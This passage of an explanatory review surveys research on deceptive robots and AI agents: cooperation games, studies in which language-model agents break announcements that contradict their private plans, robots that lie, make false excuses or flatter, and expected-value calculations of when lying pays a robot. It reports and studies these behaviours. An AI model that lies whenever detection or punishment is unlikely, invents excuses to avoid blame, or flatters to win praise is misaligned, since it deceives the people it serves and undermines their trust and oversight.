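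The NAO sometimes announced a plan and then dropped it. When the algorithm switched strategies before delivering a punishment, the robot said that it had changed its mind or was letting the person off.

### Who keeps their word

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) extended the algorithm so that it also responded to its partner's proposals. They called the new version S#, pronounced "S sharp". In their final study, 66 people played three repeated games on a computer without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. In some games, the players could send each other cheap talk from a fixed list of messages before each round.

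Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether a person played with another person or with S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise, but participants rated S# and human partners as equally clear and intelligent.

S# usually did what it proposed, because its messages described the strategy it was about to follow. Many people broke some of their commitments. Crandall told BYU News, Brigham Young University's news service, that about half of the human players lied at some point. That half includes anyone who lied, whether once in a long game or constantly.

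Pairs of S# players cooperated far more consistently than pairs of people. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people would have done nearly as well if they had kept their promises and kept cooperating once they had started. They assume that the rest of people's behaviour would have stayed the same. Players who stopped cooperating almost always lowered their own scores.

Crandall told BYU News that the algorithm learned that moral characteristics are good, but he also said that it was programmed not to lie. It did learn to stay loyal to a cooperative partner. The experiment shows that an honest machine can do well in repeated games, but not that a machine free to lie would learn to be honest.

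### Promises to a new partner every round

People have less reason to keep a promise to someone they won't meet again. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Depending on the condition, the partners were other students or agents built on the language model GPT-4. The players exchanged messages before each round and often agreed to cooperate.

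Many students then broke the agreement, more often with agents than with people. This fits earlier research, cited in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which found that people are more likely to lie and cheat when they think they are dealing with a machine.

Wang and colleagues gave their agents three personas. Cooperative agents always kept their promises, selfish agents often broke them, and fair agents broke them occasionally, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. When students knew whether their partner was a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and less often with selfish or cooperative agents.

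People may therefore exploit a machine that always keeps its word if they have nothing to fear from it. Students who met the cooperative agents disagreed about whether other students would cooperate in return or take advantage of the agents. However, the personas differed in more than how often they broke promises, and Wang and colleagues describe the link between occasionally breaking promises and cooperation as a correlation.

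### Language models that play each other

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models would keep their word over ten rounds without being told to. Each group of five agents played one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. They then rated how much they trusted one another, and these ratings became part of their instructions for the next round.

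The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The first figure is the average over ten rounds, and the figures in brackets are for the first and last rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (90, 92) | 27% (100, 21) | 98% (96, 98) |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (46, 43) | 37% (39, 27) | 99% (100, 99) |
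| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (86, 71) | 54% (95, 41) | 10% (31, 7) |
| Waiting for someone to volunteer | 29% (10, 33) | 62% (60, 58) | 66% (98, 70) |
| Contributing to a shared fund | 26% (97, 5) | 20% (100, 8) | 88% (89, 90) |
| Working at the pace of the least hard-working member | 15% (57, 11) | 0% (0, 0) | 25% (72, 10) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The Claude agents never broke an announcement in the last game, but they did so 62 percent of the time in the volunteering game.

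The sharpest change came when Claude agents split a restaurant bill. Each diner gains by ordering an expensive dish, because the others help pay for it, but everyone is better off if they all order cheap ones. In the first round, all the agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. They broke only 6 percent of their announcements in the second round, and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds.

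The agents had become more honest without becoming more cooperative. They usually announced their expensive dishes now, but they still ordered them, so they continued to earn about 2 points each instead of the 3 they could have earned. In the shared-fund game, the Claude agents became both more honest and more cooperative, and their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07. The GPT agents became just as honest but ended up contributing almost nothing.

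Other agents broke their announcements throughout. GPT agents did so at least 90 percent of the time in every round of the bill-splitting game, and Llama agents at least 95 percent of the time in the bar game. Some false announcements did no harm. When Llama agents split the bill, they usually announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and earned almost the full 3 points each.

Broken announcements became more common in only one case, when GPT agents were waiting for someone to volunteer. The rate rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 31 and 38 percent from the fourth round on. But the agent had privately planned something different from what it announced in only 4.5 percent of these broken announcements. Most of the others were apparently changes of mind, which are not lies. In the bill-splitting game, by contrast, nearly all the broken announcements by GPT and Llama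 agents contradicted their private plans. Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

In theory, the prospect of future rounds could have kept the diners cooperating. A diner who orders an expensive dish while the others order cheap ones earns 6.80 points instead of 3. If the others then ordered expensive dishes for the rest of the game, that diner would lose 1 point in each later round. Over nine more rounds, the diner would lose more than it had gained. But the instructions did not include the number of rounds remaining, and an agent could punish one liar only by raising everybody's bill.

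Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. A single Llama agent splitting the bill with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap dish when the others announced cheap dishes, even though they then ordered expensive ones. Ten rounds of experience did not close the gap. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. This doesn't explain all of their results, since two Llama agents in a group with three GPT agents earned 2.85 points a round more than the GPT agents.

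### A game of threats and false declarations

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 language-model agents play a longer game with more at stake. For up to 40 turns, the agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared biosphere. Everyone lost if it ran out. The instructions included a false claim that the agents could restore it.

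Agents could declare whom, if anyone, they would attack on the next turn. In some runs, the instructions also allowed them to lie. In others, the instructions included a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. The table shows the share of agents that survived.

| | No record of truthfulness | Record of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **No permission to lie** | 26% | 32% |
| **Permission to lie** | 40% | 47% |

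Permission to lie and memory of reputation each raised survival and left more of the biosphere intact, but neither did so by making the agents more honest. Permission to lie raised the share of false declarations from 44 to 65 percent. Memory of reputation left that share about the same and reduced only the rarest kind of falsehood, promising peace and then attacking, which made up no more than about 2 percent of declarations.

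In most false declarations, the agent either made a threat it didn't carry out or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents allowed to lie also attacked slightly more often, so they did not survive by fighting less. It is unclear why permission to lie helped.

Allowing declarations also lowered the average share of agents that survived, from 65 percent to 35 percent. But the biosphere ran out in only 7 percent of the runs with declarations, compared with 40 percent of those without.

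This evidence is preliminary. The simulations came out of a five-day workshop and used only one model, GPT-5 mini. Judging by the number of declarations, there were probably only a few dozen runs. There was no private plan to compare with each declaration, so some of the 44 percent may have been changes of mind rather than lies.

In both studies, the language-model agents played each other, not people, so the results don't show how often these models would lie to a person or whether a person's distrust would make them stop.

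### How deception spreads through a population

In a large population, a liar may never meet its victims again, so they may be unable to punish it. Lying can still die out if liars earn less than others and individuals copy those who earn more. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated this process with 100 agents in *The evolution of deception* (2021).

In each round, a few agents could contribute to a common pool. The simulation tripled the contributions and divided the total equally among everyone taking part, including free riders, who had contributed nothing. Free riders were either open defectors or deceivers, who pretended to have contributed. Agents could also sit out for a small fixed payoff.

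Some contributors paid extra to punish open defectors. Peer punishers fined the defectors they encountered, while pool punishers paid in advance for a central system of fines. Only interrogators could punish deceivers. They paid to question apparent contributors and fined the deceivers they found.

Sarkadi and colleagues compared six combinations under moderate imitation and under strong imitation, where an agent always adopts the strategy with the higher payoff. The table shows the long-run shares of free riders and of contributors, including those who punish or interrogate. The remaining agents did not play.

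| Version of the game | Contributors, moderate imitation | Free riders, moderate imitation | Contributors, strong imitation | Free riders, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceivers, both kinds of punisher | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Deceivers, both kinds of punisher | 19% | 62% | 20% | 62% |
| Deceivers, pool punishers, separate interrogators | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
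| Deceivers, peer punishers, separate interrogators | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Deceivers, pool punishers who also interrogate | 14% | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| Deceivers, peer punishers who also interrogate | 28% | 49% | 77% | 16% |

Without deceivers, peer punishers took over almost the whole population, but cooperation broke down once agents could deceive. The way the model calculates the cost of deception helps explain this. The cost is higher when a deceiver has many agents to convince and lower when trust is high. Trust rises as open defectors disappear, so punishing them successfully makes the population easier to deceive. If punishers drive out every open defector and nobody interrogates, deception costs nothing.

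When pool punishers were present, adding separate interrogators reduced deceivers from about 29 to 21 percent of the population, but open defectors rose from 32 to 38 percent. Szolnoki and Perc found something similar in their grid of cooperators and defectors, where the disappearance of open defectors could help disguised defectors.

Cooperation recovered only when imitation was strong and the same agents both punished individual defectors and interrogated suspected deceivers. Even then, the share of these agents varied widely between simulations, averaging 74 percent with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

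Larger fines reduced the number of deceivers in every version with interrogators, but did not always increase cooperation. When pool punishers were also the interrogators, the fine for deception had to exceed 800, a thousand times its usual level of 0.8, before cooperation began to improve. When peer punishers were the interrogators, much smaller increases in the fine improved cooperation.

When Sarkadi and colleagues gave deceivers perfect communication skills, deception took over even in the version where peer punishers interrogated. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because perfect skill reduces both the cost of deceiving and the chance of being caught to zero.

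## How people reward, punish and forgive a lying robot

In a simulation, the researchers decide who punishes deceivers and how severely. Real people are harder to predict. Some ignore a robot's lie, while others get angry, or retaliate once and then forget about it. A robot deciding whether to lie would need an estimate of how common each reaction is. Wagner's challenge game doesn't measure this, because he wrote the schedule of challenges himself. The figures have to come from other experiments, and in most of those the robot made mistakes or cheated instead of lying.

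### How often people punish a machine

In *Use of Praise and Punishment in Human-Robot Collaborative Teams*, Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2006) had 12 students play a game in teams of two, naming or counting objects on a screen. The researchers told the students that their partners were playing from other cities. The partners were a person, a computer, two humanoid robots and AIBO, a robot dog. Each partner got 20 percent of its answers wrong in one set of tasks and 40 percent in another. The student could award the partner points after a right answer and take points away after a wrong one.

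The students punished all five partners, and the overall differences between partners were not significant. The students seemed to punish AIBO less often than the person or the computer when it made few mistakes. Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) explain in *The carrot and the stick* that some students found AIBO very cute and did not want to punish it.

The 2008 paper adds a second experiment, in which 25 students played with AIBO and with another person. They praised AIBO more often than the person but punished both equally often. It made no difference whether the robot was in the same room.

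However, only one of the 12 students in the first experiment and five of the 25 in the second thought they had played with a real robot.

Bartneck and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that people did not punish a partner more for making more errors. But they measured the share of errors that people punished. If that share stays the same, a partner that makes twice as many errors loses points about twice as often. The penalty in the robot's decision rule works the same way, since each lie carries its own risk.

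Punishing a partner was apparently free in these games. People may hardly punish at all when they have to pay to do it. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round, players could contribute to a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In some versions, players could then pay to reward or punish each of the others.

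Every player was a person, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference in treatment therefore came from what players believed about their partners. The table shows how often players rewarded or punished when they could.

| | Partners believed to be human | Partners believed to be machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewards, when players could only reward** | 73% | 47% |
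| **Rewards, when players could do both** | 46% | 31% |
| **Punishments, when players could only punish** | 2% | about 4% |
| **Punishments, when players could do both** | 3% | about 4% |

People rewarded their partners much less when they thought those partners were machines. They may also have punished them slightly more, but punishment was too rare for the researchers to fit their statistical model to it.

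If a lie in Wagner's challenge game drew a penalty only 4 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 480 points, instead of 20, for honesty to earn more than lying. This probably overstates the problem, because the 4 percent includes every opportunity to punish, even when the partner had contributed generously. The rate for selfish partners was presumably higher. The 4 percent also comes from a game in which players were reacting to free-riding and nobody lied.

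Players contributed more when others could punish them, even though people seldom did so. When players could neither reward nor punish, people contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round to groups of supposed machines than to groups of people. This gap disappeared only when players could both reward and punish.

Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When players could only reward, those who believed their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. The possibility of punishment seemed to stop this. People may therefore take advantage of a robot that only rewards them.

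Willingness to punish also depends on what other people will think. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people, in which some players helped or punished others and another group decided whom to trust. Players earned trust by following the norms about helping and punishing, but how much they earned depended on whether humans or machines were involved. The gain was also linked to how much people thought others agreed about the norms. Someone who isn't sure whether others would approve of punishing a robot has less to gain by doing it, so a robot's risk of being punished could change as these norms settle.

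### Accusing a liar

Few of the punishment experiments involve robots that lie, but researchers have studied how people respond to other people's accusations of lying. *Understanding Dishonest Behavior* (Hu, 2022), a University of Minnesota dissertation, used a game in which a sender privately saw a die roll and reported a number to a receiver. The sender earned $3 plus $1 for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. The receiver had a 75 percent chance of winning $4 if the report was true and a 25 percent chance if it was a lie.

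The receiver therefore had some evidence of lying but no proof. If half of all reports were lies, a receiver who won nothing should put the chance of a lie at 75 percent. A receiver who accused the sender after every loss would accuse a quarter of the honest senders and miss a quarter of the liars.

In some versions of the game, the receiver could respond with either "Thank you for being an honest person!" or "It is not good to be a liar!" Senders lied less in these versions, even in the first round, before anyone had received a response, but liars did not change their behaviour significantly after receiving either message.

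The one exception was that honest people who were falsely accused became three times as likely to lie as honest people whom the receiver had thanked. Hu attributes this to moral indignation.

Only expected consequences deter a robot that calculates expected values, so a past penalty deters it only by changing its estimate of the risk. But unlike people, the robot may start with no estimate of how others will react to a lie.

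A robot won't become indignant about a false accusation, but false accusations still weaken a penalty. Suppose the person penalises a share *p* of the robot's lies and a share *q* of its honest statements, and the penalty is *F* points. The penalty then makes lying less attractive by

(*p* − *q*) × *F*.

If the person accuses the robot after every loss in Hu's game, *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.25, so a 20-point penalty deters lying only as much as a guaranteed loss of 10 points. The penalty must therefore exceed 20 points to deter a lie that gains 10 points more than the truth. If the person never made a false accusation, a penalty above 13.3 points would be enough.

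Hu also compared people who kept the same partner with people who met a new one each round. Without feedback, senders lied substantially less to a partner they would meet again, but the difference shrank when receivers could respond. Receivers accused a continuing partner less often than a stranger. They were especially lenient with partners who had seemed honest before but now appeared to have lied, apparently hoping they would be honest again. Receivers accused their partners more often when their responses were only hypothetical.

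A person who keeps quiet may still suspect a lie, so a robot that estimates suspicion by counting accusations will tend to underestimate it in long relationships, where losing trust can harm the robot most.

### Noticing that a robot cheats

People have to notice a robot's lie before they can punish it. Lies are easy to notice in rock-paper-scissors because both players can see the hands. In a 2010 experiment at Yale, Short, Hart and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play the game and cheat some of its opponents. Hart's lecture slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe a fair version of 20 rounds and a version with "verbal cheating" in three rounds.

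*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people spoke more to a robot that cheated in a game than to one that played fairly. In the verbal version, the robot announced that it had won when it had lost, which is a lie by the definition used here. In another version, it changed its hand gesture to win, so it cheated without saying anything false. People treated the robot more like an agent, meaning something that acts on its own intentions, when it changed its gesture than when it lied.

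People may mistake a robot's obviously false announcement for a malfunction. Reviewing earlier work in *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues note that people can judge a robot's deceptive actions in games as deliberate but its verbal deception as unintentional. If so, people may punish a robot less for lying aloud than for cheating silently.

People's reactions also depend on who benefits from the cheating. In a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues, which Yasuda and colleagues describe, a robot cheated to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other case. Litoiu and colleagues suggested that people have a "cheating detector" that evolved to protect them from exploitation.

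Yasuda and colleagues tested whether people react the same way to other bad behaviour. They had 80 people play 30 rounds against a NAO robot, with 20 people in each of four versions. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player or, in the control version, stretched its hand.

People showed clear emotion at the cheating, the swearing and the insults. Swearing and insults were more likely to amuse them, and cheating was more likely to make them angry, confused or surprised. The robot behaved unusually in two of the 30 rounds, or 6.7 percent of the game. Those two rounds accounted for 35 percent of everything people said to the cheating robot, 15 percent for the insulting robot, 10 percent for the swearing robot and 6.5 percent for the robot that stretched, so stretching made people no more talkative than usual.

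These experiments suggest that people readily object when a robot cheats openly for its own gain. They don't show how many people would object if they had to give something up to do so, or how often people would spot a lie about something they couldn't see.

People are much easier to fool when they rely on the robot for the facts. Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011), in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, had a robot declare the winner of each round of a game and secretly even out the wins to keep players interested. The trick relied on players assuming that the robot could perceive the game better than they could. After the researchers explained what the robot had done, some players liked the idea and others lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair.

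The robot referee is closer to Wagner's card game than rock-paper-scissors is, because the referee and the card-playing robot both announce results that people have trouble checking. People are less likely to challenge a robot they consider perceptive, whether or not it is honest.

In poker, a player can challenge a possible bluff by paying to see the opponent's hand. Kim and Suzuki, in *Comparative Study of Human Behavior in Card Playing with a Humanoid Playmate*, compared how people behaved when playing against a humanoid robot and against other people. They found that the strength of a player's hand was related to both betting and nonverbal behaviour. How often people challenge the robot therefore probably depends on their cards as well as their suspicions. A robot that measured distrust by counting challenges could overestimate it when a player had a run of good hands.

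### A robot that gives itself away

Esposito and colleagues propose programming a robot to show signs of nervousness when it lies, so that people notice its lies more easily. They call this "leakage", after the signs that people are thought to give off unintentionally when they lie. Such signs are unreliable in people. One review they cite found that only a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable, and researchers often fail to replicate findings about other signs.

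A designer can make a robot show signs of lying as consistently as needed. In the proposed experiment, a robot with an animated face helps a student play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and sometimes praises the student for a poor guess. When it does, it blinks 50 percent more often, raises its voice by 10 to 15 hertz, hesitates for up to half a second and looks afraid. A second version of the robot gives the false praise calmly, and a third gives only accurate feedback.

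Esposito and colleagues predict that people will trust the nervous liar more than the calm one, but less than the honest robot. They have published their plan but no results. In the decision rule, signs of nervousness would raise the chance of being caught, provided that people learn to read them. A robot that could switch them off would have a reason to do so before a profitable lie.

### Retaliation after a broken promise

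The best figures on punishment come from a game in which a NAO robot called Echo broke a promise. In *I Don't Believe You*, by Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 82 people played ten one-minute rounds of an asteroid-shooting game against Echo on a tablet. Occasionally, one player received a power-up to use either to blast asteroids for points or to immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds.

Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the person, but it did so during that round. The researchers had programmed it to break the promise, so the promise was a lie on the same modest reading of "believes" that applies to the card game. Most participants agreed that the robot had lied to them, with an average agreement of 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 7.

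Echo then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. The person received a power-up in the next round and could retaliate. The table shows how many did.

| | Echo apologised | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
| **Echo said it had hit the wrong button** | 14.3% of 21 | 28.6% of 21 |
| **Echo celebrated** | 30% of 20 | 60% of 20 |

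People gave up points to retaliate, as blasting asteroids earned them about 90 points on average, while immobilising the robot earned them about 58. Many of those who immobilised Echo at the first opportunity said they wanted to get back at it, but most participants also mentioned strategy. The experiment also had no version in which Echo kept its promise. Some people might have immobilised an honest robot too, so the figures may overstate how many were punishing Echo.

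When Echo had celebrated, people's anger faded quickly. At the first opportunity, 45 percent retaliated, but the overall figures imply that about 19 percent did across the next two. This may be partly because Echo showed goodwill before the last opportunity by using a power-up to blast asteroids. When Echo had blamed the wrong button, 21 percent retaliated at the first opportunity and about the same share did afterwards.

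Over all three opportunities, people immobilised the celebrating robot 0.83 times on average and the robot that claimed a mistake 0.64 times. The robot had immobilised them once, so it received less punishment than it had given, even though every player could see what it had done.

People varied widely around these averages. Of the 82 participants, 50 never immobilised Echo, 12 did so once and then stopped, and 11 did so every time. A robot in this game would need to recognise the few people who don't forgive, just as Wagner's robot had to tell rare challengers from frequent ones.

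Twenty people said they had promised Echo in return that they would not immobilise it. Of these, 90 percent never immobilised it, compared with 52 percent of the others. Those who said they had promised also trusted the robot more at the end. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been more trusting to begin with.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

How a robot behaves after people discover its lie affects how much trust it loses. After the game, people rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7. If it had claimed to hit the wrong button, its average rating was 3.54 when it apologised and 2.73 when it denied responsibility. If it had celebrated, apologising did not help in the same way, and the average rating was 2.88.

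Sebo and colleagues had expected something like this from research on people. A single dishonest act reveals more about a person's integrity than a single failure reveals about their competence, since even a great mathematician sometimes makes a mistake in addition. In a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people trusted job candidates accused of incompetence more if they apologised, and those accused of dishonesty more if they denied it. But if the denial later turned out to be false, candidates lost more trust than they would have by apologising.

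In *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, Rogers (2024) studied robots that lie for other people's benefit and what happens after the lie. In a 2023 driving simulation by Rogers and colleagues, participants had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned there had been no police.

The robot then gave one of several responses, none of which fully restored trust. A plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit to deception worked best. When the robot admitted to deceiving the driver, explaining why helped. People who heard only "I'm sorry" may have assumed that the robot had made a mistake, which would fit the leniency shown towards Echo when it blamed the wrong button.

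Most other research on repairing trust concerns robots that fail. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates how likely low trust is to recover. The chance of recovery was 21 percent after a successful delivery. After a failure, it was 10 percent if the robot gave a long explanation and 4 percent if it apologised and made a promise. Denial was the best way to keep trust high because it shifted the blame, but the researchers advise against it when the robot is at fault.

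Trust may be harder to repair when the robot's job is to provide information. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. When the robot delivered things rather than gave information, success increased trust more, failure reduced it less, and apologies worked better. People aged 18 to 24 reacted more strongly than older people, and the trust they regained soon faded. A lying robot is giving information, so estimates of trust based on delivery tasks may be too optimistic.

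An apology can also backfire if the robot promises not to lie again and then does. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

### Forgiveness and the value of honesty

The earlier calculation for repeated games assumed that the person never forgives the robot. Suppose instead that distrust costs the robot *L* points per round and that the person has a chance *f* of forgiving it after each round. With a discount factor of *d*, the later losses add up to

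*L* × *d*/(1 − *d* × (1 − *f*)).

In the earlier example, the robot gained 12 points from a lie, *L* was 5 and the person caught one lie in five. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the person never forgives, the robot's expected later loss is 19 points, so honesty earns more. If trust has a 21 percent chance of returning each round, as it did after successful deliveries, the expected loss is only 3.8 points and lying earns more. Even with a 4 percent chance, the figure for apologies and promises, the expected loss is 10.8 points, still less than the 12 gained. Honesty earns more only if the chance of forgiveness per round is below about 3 percent.

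People may forgive a lie more slowly than a failed delivery, which would make honesty more attractive than it appears from these figures. But most of the people who played against Echo never retaliated, so a lie may not cause lasting resentment.

### How a person's anger reaches the program

None of the punishments in these experiments could have deterred the robots. Sebo and colleagues had decided Echo's power-ups and the winner of every round in advance, so immobilising Echo did not change its later behaviour or the result. AIBO's share of wrong answers stayed the same however many points people took away. A human operator in another room controlled the NAO that cheated at rock-paper-scissors.

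Points affect a robot's behavior only if its program counts them. Wagner's robot responded to penalties because its program included them when calculating the value of lying. A person's anger would have the same effect only if the robot could sense it and connect it with a particular lie, and the program then lowered the value of similar lies in future.

A robot may not register a penalty for many of the lies that people notice. Suppose a person notices 80 percent of the robot's lies but shows annoyance at only half of those, and the robot recognises the annoyance 70 percent of the time. The robot then registers a penalty for 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28 percent, of its lies. This is below the break-even probability of 50 percent in Wagner's challenge game, so the robot would keep lying even though the person notices most of its lies.

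Punishment is also harder to assign when people discover a lie late. If a patient learns weeks later that a robot lied about an exercise, the robot needs a record of what it said to connect the complaint with the lie. A program that penalizes the robot's most recent statement might punish it for telling the truth.

Treating praise as a reward is also risky. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that robots that adapt to their users should give particular attention to praise, because it seems to reflect people's expectations more than punishment does. But people may praise a robot because they believe something false. If a robot wrongly tells a patient that an exercise went well, the patient may thank it, and a robot that treats thanks as a reward will learn to flatter patients.

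A robot that counts anger as a loss also has a reason to make false excuses for its lies. People retaliated about half as often when Echo falsely claimed to have hit the wrong button as when it celebrated. A robot that learned from retaliation could discover this excuse by itself. Sebo and colleagues warn designers to be careful about robots that use deception to repair trust. It would be safer to penalize the robot whenever evidence exposes a lie, such as when the person turns over a card, whether or not the person is angry.

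### Figures for the decision rule

A designer could use the figures below as starting values for the robot's decision rule, but there is a reason to be cautious about each one.

| What the robot needs to know | Closest available figure | Why it may not fit a spoken lie |
|---|---|---|
| How often people punish something they have noticed | 14 to 60% at the first opportunity (Sebo and colleagues) | Echo broke its promise openly, and some people may have immobilised it for strategic reasons |
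| How often people pay to punish a supposed machine | About 4% of opportunities (Makovi and colleagues, 2025) | Nobody made any claims, and many partners had done nothing wrong |
| How often trust returns | 4 to 21% after each event (*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*) | The robot had failed to make a delivery |

None of these experiments measured the most important number, which is how often people challenge a robot's statement when they can't see for themselves whether it is true and would lose something by wrongly challenging it. This rate is *p* in Wagner's calculation. The experiments also didn't measure how often people challenge a robot's honest statements, which determines how much of a penalty's effect is wasted.

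The number of points a robot loses when people trust it less is also unknown. People trusted Echo less after a denial, as measured by ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Converting those ratings into points would require knowing how often people would ignore the robot's advice or refuse its help as a result, and how many points it would lose each time.

With a few changes, Wagner's card game could supply most of these numbers. People would guess the colour without seeing the card, hear the robot's announcement and decide whether to pay to turn the card over. Each group would play against a robot that lied at a different rate. Researchers could count challenges to lies and to honest announcements separately, and measure how many rounds it took after a caught lie for people's rate of challenges to fall back to its starting level.

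## Which robot lies people accept

A designer who gives a robot a lying cost has to decide which lies it should apply to and how high it should be. One way is to find out which lies people would accept from a robot. Researchers have tried this with short stories, surveys and a robot that teases people, while ethicists disagree about what makes a robot's deception wrong.

### Comforting lies, hidden cameras and false complaints

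Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to read one of three stories. In one, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks a care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that cannot feel anything is helping a shop worker carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. The worker tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take its place.

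Readers rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Readers who said it could not be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 6% |
| Hidden filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 36% |
| Feigned soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 23% |

On average, readers approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the feigned soreness, though they found the two about equally deceptive. A cost of lying based only on how misleading a statement is would be about the same for both. Most readers who defended the care robot said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings.

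The stories also differ in who gains. The lie comforts Maria, the filming presumably serves the property's owner, and the complaint leaves somebody else carrying the couch. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so readers may have been reacting to who gained rather than to the kind of deception. They also disagreed widely about the lie that comforts Maria. The standard deviation of its approval ratings was 59 points, so many people must have disapproved of it even though the average reader accepted it.

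The behaviour readers liked least was a cleaning robot recording people without telling them. A lying cost would not have stopped this, because the robot never said anything false. A designer would need a separate cost for concealment to prevent it.

Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 of 161 readers named the property's owner or manager, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In each of the other stories, at least three quarters of readers said nobody else had been deceptive. The news report *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) lists developers among the people readers tended to blame for unacceptable deceptions, but few readers named them. This fits Kneer's worry about leniency towards a robot's makers.

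### False encouragement

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, including Wagner and Arkin, asked about deception meant to keep a learner going. In one scenario, an instructor falsely praises a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but doesn't intend to. In the others, someone playing the board game Connect 4 with a child or a 70-year-old loses on purpose or lets the other player cheat.

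The researchers ran three surveys in early 2023. The deceiver was a person in the first survey (86 usable responses) and a robot in the other two (82 and 78). The last survey added videos of every scenario except the swimming lesson. The table shows the share of answers in which respondents accepted the deception.

| Scenario | Person, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
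| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Connect 4, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Connect 4, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Each person answered several questions about each scenario, so these are percentages of answers, not of people. But most respondents clearly opposed deception in the two dangerous tasks, while opinion was more evenly split on a robot losing a board game on purpose.

It is harder to say that danger caused the difference. Melo Cruz and colleagues warn against comparing the scenarios directly because they also differ in other ways. Even the word "game", which appears only in the low-risk scenarios, might have influenced people. The researchers still conclude that risk and age affect whether people accept deception.

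The evidence that the learner's age affects which lies people accept is weak. When the learner was calm and doing well, 24 people in the robot text survey accepted deceiving the child but not the older adult, and only 5 accepted deceiving the older adult but not the child. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting pills, so the task could explain the difference. Connect 4 is a fairer test because both learners play the same game. Only one of the nine Connect 4 comparisons met the researchers' adjusted threshold for significance, and in that one people were more willing to deceive the older adult.

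Melo Cruz and colleagues also conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a person. Their figures for Connect 4 with a child don't fit this conclusion well. Respondents accepted deception by a person in 71 percent of answers, but by a robot in only 51 percent. A designer who applies human standards to a robot may therefore allow lies that people would not accept from a machine.

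Respondents' reasons can help set a lying cost, because many concern what happens after the lie. In the text survey, 61 percent of those who opposed any false encouragement by the pill-sorting robot said that mistakes could have serious or fatal consequences. Some opponents in the video survey said the older adult would not learn the task. Others objected to letting a 70-year-old win at Connect 4 because it was patronizing, or to letting a child win because children have to learn how to lose.

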